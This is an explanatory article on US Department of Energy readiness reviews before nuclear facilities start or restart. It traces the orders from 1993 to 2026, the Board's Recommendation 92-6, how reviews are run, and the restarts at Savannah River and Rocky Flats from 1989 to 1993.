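# Readiness reviews before starting or restarting high-hazard research operations

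## What a readiness review is and why it comes last

A readiness review is a formal check that the people, procedures and equipment of a hazardous facility are ready for safe work. It is done shortly before the facility starts or restarts, by people who did not prepare the work. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has run such reviews under a standing order since 1993, at the laboratories and weapons plants where its contractors handle plutonium, enriched uranium and radioactive waste. DOE's older orders distinguished the full operational readiness review (ORR) from the readiness assessment, which was for less demanding restarts and could be as short as a checklist. The 2024 and 2026 orders call all of these readiness reviews.

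Other industries also hold a review at this point. At US chemical plants, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers to complete a pre-startup safety review before highly hazardous chemicals enter a new or significantly modified process. NASA holds a flight readiness review shortly before a launch, where managers examine the tests and analyses and judge whether the vehicle, crew and ground systems are ready.

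### How it differs from other safety checks

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, describes the Department of Energy's (DOE's) current path for new reactors as four gates. The developer and DOE first settle contracts and a safety design agreement. The developer then submits a preliminary design, about half complete, with a preliminary safety analysis, followed by the full design with the final analysis and the operating limits. The readiness review comes after these, in the start-up phase. *DOE-STD-1271-2025* (2025), the standard behind that path, also covers the review in its last chapter, on start-up and the transition to operations.

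Suppose a laboratory installs a row of gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle plutonium through built-in gloves. Design approval establishes whether the drawings meet the standards. Hazard analysis identifies what could happen if a glove tears or a fire starts, and which controls must work, such as a fan that keeps air flowing inward and a limit on the amount of plutonium in any one box. The readiness review comes once the fan is installed and the limit is written down. Reviewers check whether the fan runs, whether anyone has tested its alarm, and whether the technician on shift knows the limit and responds correctly when the alarm sounds. Much of this requires watching people and equipment as well as reading documents. Under the Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3006-2000* (2000), reviewers observe equipment checks and dry runs, and the team leader can call for simulated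 operations.

A routine inspection covers some of the same questions as a readiness review, but work continues during an inspection unless the inspector finds a reason to stop it, whereas an operation subject to a readiness review cannot start until it is approved. The Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), the order in force since August 2026, allows a facility within its scope to start only after the review has taken place and the responsible official has given approval.

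The hazard analysis and the controls that follow from it make up the facility's safety basis. Its main parts are a documented safety analysis, which describes the hazards and the measures that prevent accidents or make them less severe, and the technical safety requirements, which are the limits that operators must stay within. The Department of Energy (DOE) or, in some cases, its delegate approves the safety basis beforehand. Reviewers confirm that the documents are in order, but they mainly check that the controls are in place in the facility. *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2025), a DOE order for its nuclear energy office, lists "proper implementation of the documented safety basis" among the things to verify. Reviewers don't repeat the hazard analysis, so even a well-run review can miss a hazard that the analysts overlooked.

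How much review a facility gets depends partly on its hazard category, DOE's ranking of nuclear facilities by the harm an accident could do. An accident could have significant consequences beyond the site boundary in category 1, across the site in category 2, and only close to the work itself in category 3. DOE's readiness orders covered all three categories from 1995 until 2026, when the new order dropped category 3.

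### Why starting and restarting need a gate of their own

Steady operation produces daily evidence of how well a plant works. That evidence doesn't exist before a plant's first start-up, because the equipment is new, the operators have practised only without the hazard present, and nobody has yet followed the procedures in real operation. This helps explain why DOE wants an outside review before the first reactor start-up, before a new plant opens and before an old plant takes on a new nuclear mission.

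Restarts are less obvious, since the plant has worked before. The Department of Energy's 2026 order is helpful here because of the way it defines a shutdown. An idle facility does not count as shut down if it meets five conditions:

- its safety equipment still works, and staff have kept up its maintenance and testing;
- operators and support staff have kept their knowledge and skills through training;
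- the operating, alarm and emergency procedures are current;
- the controls in the safety basis, and control over changes to the plant, remain fully in force;
- managers have identified any gaps in performance, put temporary remedies in place and are tracking the permanent ones.

This list also describes what deteriorates in a plant that nobody is using. Instruments drift out of calibration, experienced operators leave, and the written procedure no longer matches the plant after engineers alter it. These problems do not show until someone tries to run the plant.

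How long that decay takes is a matter of judgement, and the Department of Energy (DOE) has changed its limit over time. DOE's *Verification of Readiness to Start Up or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2010) normally required a review after a shutdown of six months for a category 1 facility and twelve months for category 2. DOE's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024) set twelve months for every category, and the 2026 order sets twenty-four. A major modification also requires a review, as does any shutdown, however brief, that a DOE official has ordered for safety reasons. A short maintenance stop does not, provided the contractor restarts under approved procedures that give specific directions for normal operation.

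Managers are also under pressure to resume operations. An idle plant still costs money while its programme falls behind schedule, and the managers who must declare it ready are usually also responsible for its output. Even an honest manager who has spent a year repairing a facility is badly placed to notice what the repairs left out. The pressure also affects the review itself. The Department of Energy's 2024 order allowed the contractor's review and DOE's own to run in parallel in limited cases, expressly to shorten the time to restart.

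### Who takes part

DOE owns the sites, hires companies or university consortia as contractors to run them, and writes most of the safety rules. Its readiness orders exempt work licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses civilian reactors.

Line management is the chain of managers responsible for doing the work. DOE defines this chain as running unbroken from the Secretary of Energy through programme and field managers to the contractors and subcontractors. The start-up approval authority, who decides whether a facility may start, is also a line manager and, depending on the case, may be anyone from a senior contractor official to the Secretary. Reviewers are outside the line management of the work they review, and the authority uses their report as a basis for its decision.

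Because DOE largely regulates itself, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (the Board) to give it outside advice. The Board is an independent body within the executive branch that examines the design, construction, operation and decommissioning of DOE's defence nuclear facilities. According to DOE's third annual report to Congress on the Board, the Board sends recommendations to the Secretary, who may accept or reject each one in whole or in part and must prepare a plan for any he or she accepts. The Board cannot order DOE to do anything. Its influence comes from its expertise and from publicity, since its recommendations go into public reading rooms and the *Federal Register*.

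### Recommendation 92-6

The Board had already called for readiness reviews at particular plants, including one building at the Rocky Flats plutonium plant in Colorado, before it addressed the method itself on 26 August 1992. The central principle of *Recommendation 92-6 to the Secretary of Energy*, by the Board's chairman, John T. Conway (1992), is that an operational readiness review confirms a readiness that line management has already achieved. The review begins after the managers directly responsible have concluded, on a sound basis, that the facility is ready. Its purpose is to let top management reach the same conclusion independently.

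If line managers have done their job, the reviewers should find little, and what they find should be quick to fix before start-up. A long list of findings therefore reflects badly on the managers, though it may also show that the reviewers were diligent.

The Board attributed five harms to a review that starts too early:

- It hides incompetence and other defects in line management, whether the contractor's or DOE's.
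- Managers use it to get ready, when its job is to verify that they are. The Board's word for this was "crutch".
- Safety deficiencies come to light later than they would have under effective line managers.
- People resort to measures that compensate for a deficiency and leave the deficiency itself in place.
- The review loses its value as independent confirmation.

The Board links early reviews to late discovery because it compares them with managers searching for problems themselves throughout the preparation. Managers who know that a team of experts is coming to list the problems have less reason to look for them, so more problems remain unfound until the team arrives. By then the start date is close, which would also explain the drift towards compensating measures, since posting a guard beside a broken alarm is quicker than replacing it. Reviewers who have told a contractor what to fix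 also lose independence, because they end up judging the results of their own advice.

This argument rests on experience, and the letter offers no cases or counts to support it. The letter also doesn't settle how outsiders should help a struggling project. Later practice at the Department of Energy suggests one answer, which is to keep help separate from verification. The department's office for cleaning up old weapons sites has a set of project reviews meant to catch problems early. The *Standard Review Plan* (2017) describes these reviews and includes a module on achieving readiness. A manager can ask for that kind of help without using the final review to get it.

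The Board also set requirements for an acceptable review. No senior member of the team may be responsible for the work under review. When the contractor conducts its own ORR, DOE's must follow it, and must not begin until the contractor has told DOE in writing that the facility is ready to operate. The criteria must state the scope and the factors each expert will use to judge performance. The review must cover the competence of the contractor's operating staff and of the DOE field staff who direct the contractor, including the Facility Representative, DOE's resident overseer at the plant. The team must also conclude whether the facility will comply with DOE's rules. Where it will not, the team must be satisfied that the exceptions have a written justification and formal approval, and that they do not unduly weaken protection of the public and the workers.

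### DOE's answer

Watkins (1992), then Secretary of Energy, accepted the recommendation in October. He wrote that DOE had already reviewed its experience with large ORRs after the one at the K-Reactor at Savannah River, and was drafting an order and a technical standard. Watkins (1993), in *Implementation Plan for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) Recommendation 92-6*, promised the order by 1 March 1993. Under the plan, major start-ups, and restarts after a shutdown ordered by the Secretary, would need ORRs by both the contractor and DOE headquarters. In lesser cases, a DOE field office would make a readiness assessment after the contractor's ORR. The plan also followed the graded approach, in which the depth of a review is proportionate to the hazard and complexity of the work.

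The Board accepted the plan only on conditions, and two of its objections show how easily a plan's wording can weaken the principle. DOE had proposed that the team leader and a majority of the members be independent of the facility. Conway (1993) pointed out that this would still allow someone responsible for the work to serve as a senior member. DOE's list of prerequisites for starting a review also did not clearly state that the facility had to be ready to operate, so the Board wanted a formal memorandum from the contractor establishing that it was.

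The Board was also wary of the graded approach. DOE had written that reviewers "should" consider its list of topics within a graded approach. The Board preferred that they "shall" address every topic and adjust the effort to the risk. A low-hazard facility's training records would then get a brief look, whereas a reviewer following DOE's wording might skip them.

O'Leary (1993), who had succeeded Watkins, accepted the conditions in May and moved the deadline to September. O'Leary (1993) delivered the order and the standard on 15 September, six and a half months after the original date for the order. The Board had wanted the order to cover the assembly and disassembly of nuclear weapons explicitly, but DOE moved that work to a separate recommendation, 93-1. DOE then replaced the order with *Startup and Restart of Nuclear Facilities* (Department of Energy, 1995). Within a month, the Defense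 Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1995) closed Recommendation 92-6, a little over three years after issuing it.

The 1995 order adopted most of what the Board had asked for. It barred people from the responsible line offices from senior positions on the team unless the approval authority made an exception, and it placed DOE's review after the contractor's. The review had to address every core requirement on a fixed list of topics unless there was a written reason for leaving one out. Under the Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3006-95* (1995), work may not start until the facility has reached a state of readiness and someone has then verified that state. The order itself expressed this more clumsily, stating that reviews were not tools for line management "to confirm readiness", although the Board had said that confirming readiness was their purpose. The Department of Energy's 2003 revision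 corrected the verb to "achieve", and the 2010 order kept it.

The statements of purpose in the 2024 and 2026 orders omit that sentence and describe reviews only as verifying readiness. Since August 2026, a facility undergoes one review, by DOE or by the contractor, instead of two in sequence. When a category 1 or 2 facility restarts after more than two years idle, the contractor reviews its own readiness, and a senior contractor official approves the restart unless DOE steps in.

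## The steps, findings and cost of a Department of Energy review

Under the Department of Energy's 2010 order, a large start-up at a DOE nuclear site went through two reviews, first the contractor's and then DOE's own, as the Board had asked in Recommendation 92-6. Most DOE start-ups and restarts of the 2010s took place under this order. The August 2026 order cut the two reviews to one.

### Which events lead to a review, and who approves the start

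The 2010 order required a review before any facility in hazard categories 1 to 3 started or restarted, unless staff were resuming routine work after a short interruption. The reason for the start determined which kind of review DOE itself had to hold and how senior the approving official had to be.

| Event | DOE's own review | Who approves the start |
|---|---|---|
| New facility with a new safety basis | ORR | Secretary of Energy or a delegate (categories 1 and 2); programme head or a delegate (category 3) |
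| Conversion of a facility to a new nuclear mission | ORR | The same officials |
| Move up into category 1, 2 or 3 | ORR | The same officials |
| Shutdown on a DOE official's order, for safety reasons | ORR | An official at the level of the one who ordered it |
| Violation of a safety limit | ORR | An official at the level of the one who approved the limit |
| New category 1 or 2 activity, short of a whole facility, with a new safety basis | Readiness assessment | An official at the level of the one who approved the safety basis |
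| Long shutdown, category 1 or 2 | Readiness assessment | Programme head, or a delegate for category 2 |
| Substantial modification, category 1 or 2 | Readiness assessment | Programme head or a delegate |
| Other starts that need a review | None; the contractor holds a readiness assessment | Whoever the approved notification names, possibly a senior contractor official |

The programme head is the senior headquarters official responsible for the work, such as an assistant secretary. A safety limit is a bound on a variable such as temperature or pressure that protects the barriers around radioactive material. DOE managers could also require a review in cases not on the list, and an official at the same level then had to approve the start.

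After a safety shutdown, restarting required approval from the level of management that had ordered the shutdown, so a local manager could not undo a decision made at headquarters. The department's order was inconsistent about delegation. Its main text let the programme head delegate approval after a modification to a category 1 facility but not after a long shutdown, while the attachment for contractors allowed delegation after a long shutdown but not after a modification.

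The Department of Energy's *Planning and Conduct of Operational Readiness Reviews* (2000), an edition of technical standard 3006, called for a full ORR when a category 1 or 2 facility restarted after a long shutdown or a significant modification. By 2010, DOE accepted a readiness assessment in both cases.

The two kinds of review followed the same steps, but an ORR had to address every core requirement unless a recent independent review had covered it and found it satisfactory. For a readiness assessment, managers could leave out a core requirement if they justified it in writing. Senior members of an ORR team also could not come from the responsible line offices. For a readiness assessment, the order only stopped people from reviewing work for which they were directly responsible.

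A readiness assessment could be very light, and DOE's order forbade the department and its contractors to create similar reviews under another name. Contractors could still grade their reviews finely. At the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which processes enriched uranium, the contractor BWXT Y-12 followed its manual *Planning and Achieving Operational Readiness* (2007). The manual split readiness assessments into two levels and provided a checklist for routine starts that did not count as a readiness assessment. A plant safety committee could recommend moving a start from one level to the other if it gave its reasons. Reducing an operational readiness review (ORR) to a readiness assessment required an exemption from the order.

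### From notification to the contractor's declaration

Each quarter, unless DOE set another interval, the contractor sent DOE a startup notification report that looked at least a year ahead. For each planned start, the report described the work, explained why the facility was idle, stated when it had last run, and proposed a type of review and an approving official. No review could begin until DOE had approved the report, so the type of review was settled well before the planned start. Under the contractor's manual at Y-12, giving less than twelve months' notice counted as a breach of DOE's order and required a written justification.

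The Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Operational Readiness Reviews* (2003), a handbook for team leaders, sets out the timetable followed here, which it describes as idealised. About six months ahead, the contractor's managers and DOE's managers each write a plan of action for their own review. Each plan names the team leader and defines the buildings, equipment and programmes that the review will cover. Under the 2010 order, the approval authority had to approve both plans.

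The managers being reviewed drafted the scope of the review, a potential weakness, but the fixed list of core requirements limited what they could leave out. Standard 3006 distinguishes the breadth of a review, meaning the core requirements it covers, from its depth, which can range from a quick look at the records to a check of every record, person and room involved. The reviewers, not the managers, decided the depth. About three months ahead, the team wrote an implementation plan with its criteria and the evidence it would collect for each, and only the team leader had to approve it.

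The plan of action also listed the prerequisites, the conditions that had to be met before the review could begin. The order called for measurable actions or deliverables under each core requirement. For example, a prerequisite could be that every operator on the roster has passed the qualification examination, but not simply that training is adequate. DOE also had its own prerequisites, because its field office had to show that it was ready to oversee the facility once it was running.

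In the handbook's timetable, the contractor's review comes about eight weeks before DOE's. It covers the same topics in greater depth, and the contractor should have dealt with its findings three weeks before DOE's team arrives. The handbook says this "is not a time to rush", but the timetable leaves at most five weeks for both the review and the corrections. DOE's science office allowed some overlap when a contractor was starting a series of similar units, such as gloveboxes in a line. Under DOE's *Evaluating and Conducting Readiness Assessments*, the two reviews could then proceed in parallel, provided the contractor had finished reviewing each phase before DOE began on it.

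The contractor then certified in a Readiness to Proceed Memorandum that the facility was ready. The Department of Energy (DOE) order allowed the contractor to do this with "a manageable list of open prestart issues", each with a schedule for closing it, but did not limit the number of issues. A contractor under pressure could use that phrase to declare readiness early, which the Board had tried to prevent in 1992. As a safeguard, DOE's field staff had to check the prerequisites and the contractor's corrections, and document these checks, before the approval authority let the review start.

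### DOE's review and its findings

The team leader chose the members, who had to have technical experience in their area, experience assessing performance, and knowledge of the facility. The leader also had to document that they had no conflicts of interest. In an example from the Department of Energy (DOE) handbook, mentors whom DOE had sent to a facility to improve how it worked could not then join the team that judged the result.

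The handbook recommends that reviewers on site start with records and interviews of managers, then watch operations, and leave the interviews that test operators' knowledge until last. By then the reviewers have seen some mistakes, and the interviews help them tell one person's lapse from a general problem. Reviewers may not direct operations or distract the operators, and they step in only if they see an immediate danger. The team meets every day, and site staff hear about each possible finding as it emerges, so that they can correct factual errors before the report is written.

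At the end, the team agrees on how to classify each finding. A pre-start finding is a deficiency the contractor must correct before operation begins. A post-start finding can be corrected afterwards, but the contractor must have an approved plan for doing so before the facility may start. Lesser points become observations. Under the 2010 order, the ORR report also had to state whether the contractor and DOE had agreed on a set of safety requirements, whether these were binding, and whether the facility met them or had approved compensatory measures in place (temporary safeguards that stand in for ones not yet working). It also had to state whether the team believed that the public, the workers and the environment would be adequately protected. Members who disagreed could record a dissenting opinion.

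The handbook assumes that every team will find something to correct before the start. The team also has the harder task of judging whether the findings together show that the facility was never ready. If they do, correcting them one by one is not enough, because the process meant to make the facility ready has failed. The handbook tells the team to wait overnight before making this conclusion final. The review can then stop, or continue to the end with an unsatisfactory result, and a smaller team can return later to the areas that failed. In a few cases before 2003, DOE had to repeat the whole review with a new team and new plans.

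Line management, rather than the reviewers, approved the corrections. For each finding, the contractor prepared a closure package that described the correction, gave evidence that it was complete and explained why it was sufficient. An organisation chosen by the approval authority then verified the pre-start items. Once the contractor and DOE had resolved all of these, the authority "may approve" the start, so closing every finding did not guarantee permission to operate.

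### The core requirements and how reviewers test them

The 2010 order had seventeen core requirements. It listed them in a single series, but they fall into five groups:

- The people in the plant. The contractor has selected and trained its operators and support staff, there are enough of them, and they know their jobs and work with discipline. Everyone understands who is responsible for safety.
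- Procedures and safety documents. The safety basis is approved and in force. Operating procedures are accurate, and staff use only the latest revision. There is a plan for bringing the plant up to full operation in stages.
- Equipment. The vital safety systems work, and records of tests and calibration prove it. After any modifications, the plant still matches its description in the safety documents.
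- Programmes. These include fire protection, radiation protection, maintenance, emergency preparedness and criticality safety, which is the prevention of an accidental chain reaction. The contractor also runs regular drills and has a working system for finding and correcting its own problems.
- DOE's own staff. The DOE officials who direct and oversee the contractor are competent, and their oversight works. DOE's team also judges whether the contractor's review was good enough.

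The last group applied only to DOE's review. Regulators rarely check their own people when approving a plant, but the Board had asked for this in 1992.

Reviewers break each core requirement into objectives and criteria, and test these against records, interviews and what they see people do. The Department of Energy's handbook includes a sample form, dated February 2003, for a review of chemical processing at Y-12. The objective was that the plant's safety equipment matched its documents and that staff controlled any changes to that equipment. For one criterion under that objective, the form lists 23 documents, interviews with 18 people and five activities that the reviewer watched, including a test of a high-temperature interlock.

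The result was mostly favourable. Labels and drawings agreed well with the equipment, and the engineers knew their systems. The reviewer nevertheless marked the criterion as not met and raised three issues. One was that the plant had graded its pipes and valves for safety importance but not its software, so a software change could escape the safety check that other changes went through. The reviewer found this by comparing the plant's definition of a "component" with its equipment lists, and would not have seen it on a walk through the plant.

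Reviewers can't watch the real operation in a facility that has not yet started. The handbook therefore calls for the closest simulation that the shutdown allows, with real or substitute material, and sets aside about three days for it. A simulation can't fully replace the real operation, which is one reason for the core requirement on a staged start-up plan. The plan must include tests after start-up that confirm the equipment, the procedures and the operators' performance together.

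### An invented example

This invented example uses the row of gloveboxes described earlier. The safety basis relies on an alarm that sounds when the fan's airflow drops, and on workers who then leave the room at once.

The criterion is that operators respond to the alarm as the current procedure directs. The reviewer checks the alarm's last four calibration records, the training files of all sixteen operators and the copy of the procedure at each workstation. She asks for an alarm drill on both the day and night shifts, then interviews six operators.

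The calibration records are in order, and the day shift leaves the room within a minute. On the night shift, one operator silences the alarm and goes to look at the fan's control panel while two colleagues keep working. Their workstation has an old revision of the procedure, which told operators to check the panel first. When interviewed, four of the six operators describe the old sequence. The reviewer records as a deficiency that operators do not respond to the alarm correctly, because neither the training nor the workstation copies were updated when the procedure changed.

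The team has to judge whether the facility could run safely while someone corrects the fault. It could not, because leaving is the workers' only protection if the fan fails, so this is a pre-start finding. Replacing the old copy would take ten minutes but would not close the finding. The closure package would have to explain why the old copy was still there, and show that someone had checked the other workstations, retrained the operators and repeated the drill on every shift. If retraining took too long, the contractor might propose a compensatory measure, such as a supervisor in the room whose only job is to order people out. DOE would have to formally approve the measure.

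The reviewer also notices that the drill schedule stops six months after the start. The drill programme is a core requirement too, but the team makes this a post-start finding because the operators will have practised recently when work begins and the contractor has months to extend the schedule.

### What one review takes

According to the Department of Energy's handbook, a full operational readiness review (ORR) needs up to 30 people for about two weeks, the first mostly for observation and the second for writing. A review of limited scope may need only 10 to 15 people for a week. The handbook describes two weeks as "a challenging but achievable goal", and team members should expect long days, some night shifts and perhaps a working Saturday.

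At five days a week, the larger team spends a combined 300 working days on site and the smaller one 50 to 75. The handbook calls for a knowledgeable member of the site's staff to be assigned full-time to each reviewer, which would double those numbers. If the contractor's own review were the same size, the two full reviews would take about 1,200 working days, not counting the planning, a preliminary visit of two or three days, the drills and the corrections.

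The handbook's timetable allows about ten weeks from the start of the contractor's review to the end of DOE's, and the contractor must then close DOE's pre-start findings. Throughout this time the plant has a full crew and produces nothing, which for a large facility probably costs more than the reviewers do.

The handbook gives no prices. The 2010 order required final reports to include lessons learned, but not the hours or money spent. Working days are therefore the best general guide to cost, though they reflect what DOE planned for rather than how long reviews actually took.

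### Evidence from many reviews

DOE has compiled the experience from its reviews mainly as advice. The handbook's chapter of lessons draws on team leaders' reports from many earlier reviews and includes some problems that only a practical test would reveal. The safety basis requires regular tests of safety equipment, but staff in new facilities repeatedly found that they could not carry them out because test points were missing or out of reach, or because another interlock prevented the test. In other cases, the test they carried out did not exercise the function that the safety basis relied on. Late approval of the safety basis was another frequent problem because it left too little time to turn its limits into procedures. After reviews, managers sometimes corrected the symptom in a finding but not its cause.

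These are plausible lessons from people who were there, but the handbook gives no counts, so a reader can't tell whether a problem turned up in three reviews or thirty. The team leaders also saw the facilities only up to the start, so their evidence doesn't cover what went wrong afterwards or whether a review should have caught it.

In January 2007 DOE set up a group to revise its whole system of readiness reviews. *Formation of a Working Group on Operational Readiness Reviews* (2007) cites "long standing issues" with carrying out the guidance. The group was to improve the guidance on when an ORR is necessary, how to develop the review criteria, and what a startup notification report should contain. It was also to make reviewer training more performance-oriented. After fourteen years of standing orders, sites were evidently still unsure when the full review applied. The agenda covered how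 reviews were administered but did not include a study of whether they caught what they should.

The timetable for this work was optimistic. A new order was to enter formal concurrence by April 2007, the standard by June and the handbook by August, but DOE did not approve the order until April 2010. The Department of Energy's *Planning and Conducting Readiness Reviews* (2010), the new edition of Standard 3006, followed in May. The Department of Energy's *Team Leader's Good Practices for Readiness Reviews* (2015) replaced the old handbook more than eight years after the group first met.

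Ten years after the working group began, DOE's clean-up office was still dissatisfied. The Department of Energy's *Achieving Readiness for Nuclear Facilities Operation* (2017) lists performance criteria in 22 areas, partly to reduce "the subjectivity of the review process" under the 2010 order. It also claims that nearly all sites understood that the order required a review, but few realised it also expected them to have a process for getting ready. If that is right, many sites had missed the main point of Recommendation 92-6 a quarter of a century after the Board made it. However, the claim is one office's impression and is not based on a survey.

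Nobody can easily tell whether the reviews work, because there is no comparison group. Every facility that met the conditions had to have a review. Those that restarted without one had stopped only briefly for routine reasons, so they would be expected to have fewer problems anyway. Serious accidents are also so rare that a facility might well run for years without an accident even if it was never reviewed. The number of findings doesn't help much either, because it also depends on how diligent the review team was. Much of the benefit may also come before a review begins, when managers who know that outsiders are coming fix problems that then never appear in any report.

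The two-review system provided a partial test of the contractor's own review. DOE's team examined the same facility a few weeks after the contractor's reviewers had finished and the contractor had corrected what they found. Most of DOE's findings were problems that the contractor's reviewers had missed or that the contractor had corrected badly. Across many sites, DOE's findings would give a rough measure of how many problems get past a contractor's own review. They would not include problems that both teams missed, which only the facility's later operation could reveal. A facility that has a single review, as under the 2026 order, produces no second set of findings.

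## Savannah River and Rocky Flats, 1989–1993

DOE developed its modern readiness review while trying to restart plants at two weapons sites. Reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina made tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the explosive power of warheads. Rocky Flats in Colorado made plutonium components for warheads. By 1990, safety problems had shut down the Savannah River reactors and the plutonium buildings at Rocky Flats.

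### Why K-Reactor stopped

In August 1988, operators starting up Savannah River's P-Reactor saw abnormalities they could not explain but continued the startup. The incident, described in *Nuclear Safety* (1991), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), raised concerns about complacency among DOE and contractor staff, poor procedures and training, and ineffective DOE oversight. P-Reactor shut down on 17 August. The K and L reactors were already down for routine work, and DOE kept all three shut while it made improvements.

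DOE chose to restart K-Reactor first. Westinghouse, which replaced DuPont as the site's contractor in April 1989, proposed restarting it in September 1990. DOE later announced a date of December 1990, and then the summer of 1991. The reactor started on 8 June 1992.

Much of the delay came from the state of the plant. In September 1990, about 84 percent of K-Reactor's preventive maintenance was overdue, up from 58 percent in June 1989. Westinghouse's managers had put off some of it to protect the restart date. Then, during testing, engineers found reversed wiring in the system that would stop the reactor after an earthquake by injecting a neutron-absorbing liquid. They also found that a motor-driven valve would not open under full pressure because its wiring was too small. The new amplifiers for the control rods arrived with loose and missing parts, and testing them took until January 1991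 instead of May 1990.

The list of required work also kept growing, gaining about 100 items by October 1990, but Westinghouse's schedule allowed no extra time for them. K-Reactor could not have started that December anyway, because DOE had promised to complete an environmental impact statement first.

### Retraining the operators

In February 1990, the Board stated in Recommendation 90-1 that DOE had not properly worked out what training its reactor operators and supervisors needed. According to Watkins (1992), DOE responded by defining the qualifications for each post and comparing them with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. It gave operators and supervisors written and oral examinations, then rewrote the training to cover what they had got wrong. Staff also checked the drawings of safety systems against the plant so that operators did not learn from inaccurate ones. Operators had to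 qualify on revised normal and emergency procedures.

The operators' lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. In August 1990, DOE representatives watched a control room crew drain radioactive coolant from K-Reactor. The crew was supposed to monitor a tritium sensor for signs of a leak. The sensor had been behaving irregularly, but the operators declared it working, and nobody looked at it until a DOE representative prompted them and they found it was not working. A supervisor said the problem was not important, and the operations manager, who was there to provide oversight, appeared to want the draining to continue.

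GAO had already recommended a plan for changing such attitudes, with milestones and ways to measure progress. DOE rejected the idea in October 1990, arguing among other things that its ORR would assess the safety culture before restart. That was a lot to expect of one short review, since people tend to behave better in front of inspectors, although the operators had performed badly in August with DOE watching.

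The retraining seems to have worked. In its *Annual Report to Congress* (1993), the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board called K-Reactor's training programme effective and said its operators knew noticeably more. It also criticised DOE for failing to apply the lessons at other plants on the site.

### K-Reactor's review and its seven weeks of operation

Westinghouse and DOE both conducted operational readiness reviews of K-Reactor during 1991. DOE's two internal safety offices observed the department's review and judged it competent. At public meetings on 20 and 21 December, the Board concluded that DOE had done enough on training and the outstanding safety issues for the reactor to restart.

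Savannah River's K Reactor once ran at 2,000 to 2,700 megawatts, and in 1989 Westinghouse expected to restart it at about half of full power. In autumn 1990, accident analyses cast doubt on that figure. One suggested a limit of 36 percent. Another found that the control and safety rods might overheat and melt after a loss of coolant, which could push the limit below 21 percent. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's Recommendation 91-5 set a ceiling of 30 percent of historical power until DOE had finished further studies, and DOE said it had no plans to go higher.

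In March 1992, after the reviews and the Board's meetings, a site worker told the Board's staff about possible problems with the leak-test data for the reactor's heat exchangers. DOE reported that the reactor later started safely, ran for seven weeks of operation and testing, and shut down as planned on 30 July 1992 (Watkins 1993). DOE replaced heat exchangers during the outage that followed and planned to install new safety rods before the next start, in May 1993.

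### HB-Line

HB-Line, also at Savannah River, processed plutonium-238, which DOE needed to meet commitments to NASA. The plant had been idle since 1987. Westinghouse and DOE reviewed its readiness in the summer of 1991, and it restarted in July. Seven days later plutonium-238 contaminated workers, and operations stopped until October. They stopped again on 20 November, after staff found zirconium, a prohibited material, in the plant. HB-Line resumed on 13 December and ran until March 1992, when it stopped for a third time because of a safety question about the ventilation of another processing plant, H-Canyon.

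DOE's Office of Nuclear Safety was the first to question the approval process. On 11 March 1992, the worker who mentioned the heat exchangers also gave the Board's staff the name of a colleague who thought the HB-Line reviews had serious problems. Westinghouse employees who had taken part in the reviews shared these doubts, and the Board opened a formal investigation.

On 21 May, before the final report was issued, the Board asked DOE in Recommendation 92-1 to postpone restarting HB-Line until the investigation was complete and the safety issues were resolved. Eight days later, in Recommendation 92-3, it asked for both reviews to be done again. The Board called the 1991 reviews "premature, limited in scope, and inadequate" and thought some of their conclusions were suspect.

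Its most specific complaint was about how the reviewers sorted safety issues into those that needed a solution before restart and those that could wait until afterwards, much like the pre-start and post-start findings of later orders. Several issues had moved from the first group to the second without the agreement of certain members of DOE's team. If managers can make that change over a reviewer's objection, they may classify issues to meet the restart date rather than by how serious they are.

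Recommendation 92-3 therefore asked for written criteria, set in advance, for deciding what could wait. It also asked for:

- a formal memorandum from Westinghouse, after its own review, requesting approval to restart;
- a DOE team of experienced people, most of them independent of HB-Line's management;
- a clear separation between any help DOE gave Westinghouse and DOE's own review;
- a fresh look at the plant's safety analysis, to make sure that it covered every credible accident.

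The last item went beyond readiness. The Board accepted that HB-Line might not endanger the public outside the site, but nobody had adequately assessed an accidental ground-level release, which would expose the site's workers.

The new reviews ran from September to November 1992 and led to corrections in fire protection, operator training, radiation protection and compliance with DOE's orders. The Board held a public hearing on 15 December and scheduled further deliberations for 5 January, but Watkins approved the restart on 29 December.

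### Buildings 559 and 707 at Rocky Flats

In May 1990 the Board recommended, in Recommendation 90-4, that ORRs be carried out before plutonium processing resumed at Rocky Flats. DOE planned to reopen the plant one building at a time, starting with Building 559, the analytical chemistry laboratory, followed by Building 707 and then the others. The first review was meant to set the standard for the rest, so a weak one would have undermined the later reviews.

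DOE reviewed Building 559 in mid-1991. The Board judged the review premature and inadequate, and in September it specified the requirements for a better one in Recommendation 91-4. DOE and the new contractor, EG&G, started again. This time EG&G had to declare in writing that the building was ready, and DOE's local office had to agree. Reviewers checked what operators had learned during requalification, the calibration records of safety systems, and whether procedures and training reflected changes to the plant. DOE also checked the building against 43 of its own orders and confirmed that temporary measures were in place where it fell short.

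The Board accepted the result in January 1992, a delay of roughly half a year from the first review. The Board normally only advises, but at Rocky Flats it had something close to a veto. Congress had barred the Secretary by law from resuming plutonium operations in any building there until the Board was satisfied with DOE's response to three of its recommendations on safety standards and long-term improvements. The Board approved Building 559 in February.

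That same month, Watkins announced that Rocky Flats would not resume plutonium production, citing international developments. Building 559 resumed operations, now in support of the clean-up.

Plutonium had also collected in Building 707's ventilation ducts over the years, and the Board was concerned that enough might build up to set off an accidental chain reaction. EG&G finished clearing or replacing the ducts in August 1992. DOE conducted its review that autumn, pausing while several team members reviewed HB-Line. The review covered only the remaining work, heating plutonium residues to turn them into a safer form for storage. The team reported in December, and DOE expected to start the work by mid-February 1993. After public hearings early that year, the Board found the corrections adequate.

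### From separate cases to a common rule

Until late 1991, DOE handled these restarts largely case by case. On 12 November 1991, Watkins issued a notice, SEN-16B-91, on approving major new facilities and restarting those shut down for safety reasons. An attachment set out the Secretary's approval process. It came too late for HB-Line's first restart. The Board praised the notice but wanted DOE to specify what a satisfactory review had to contain and exactly when one was necessary.

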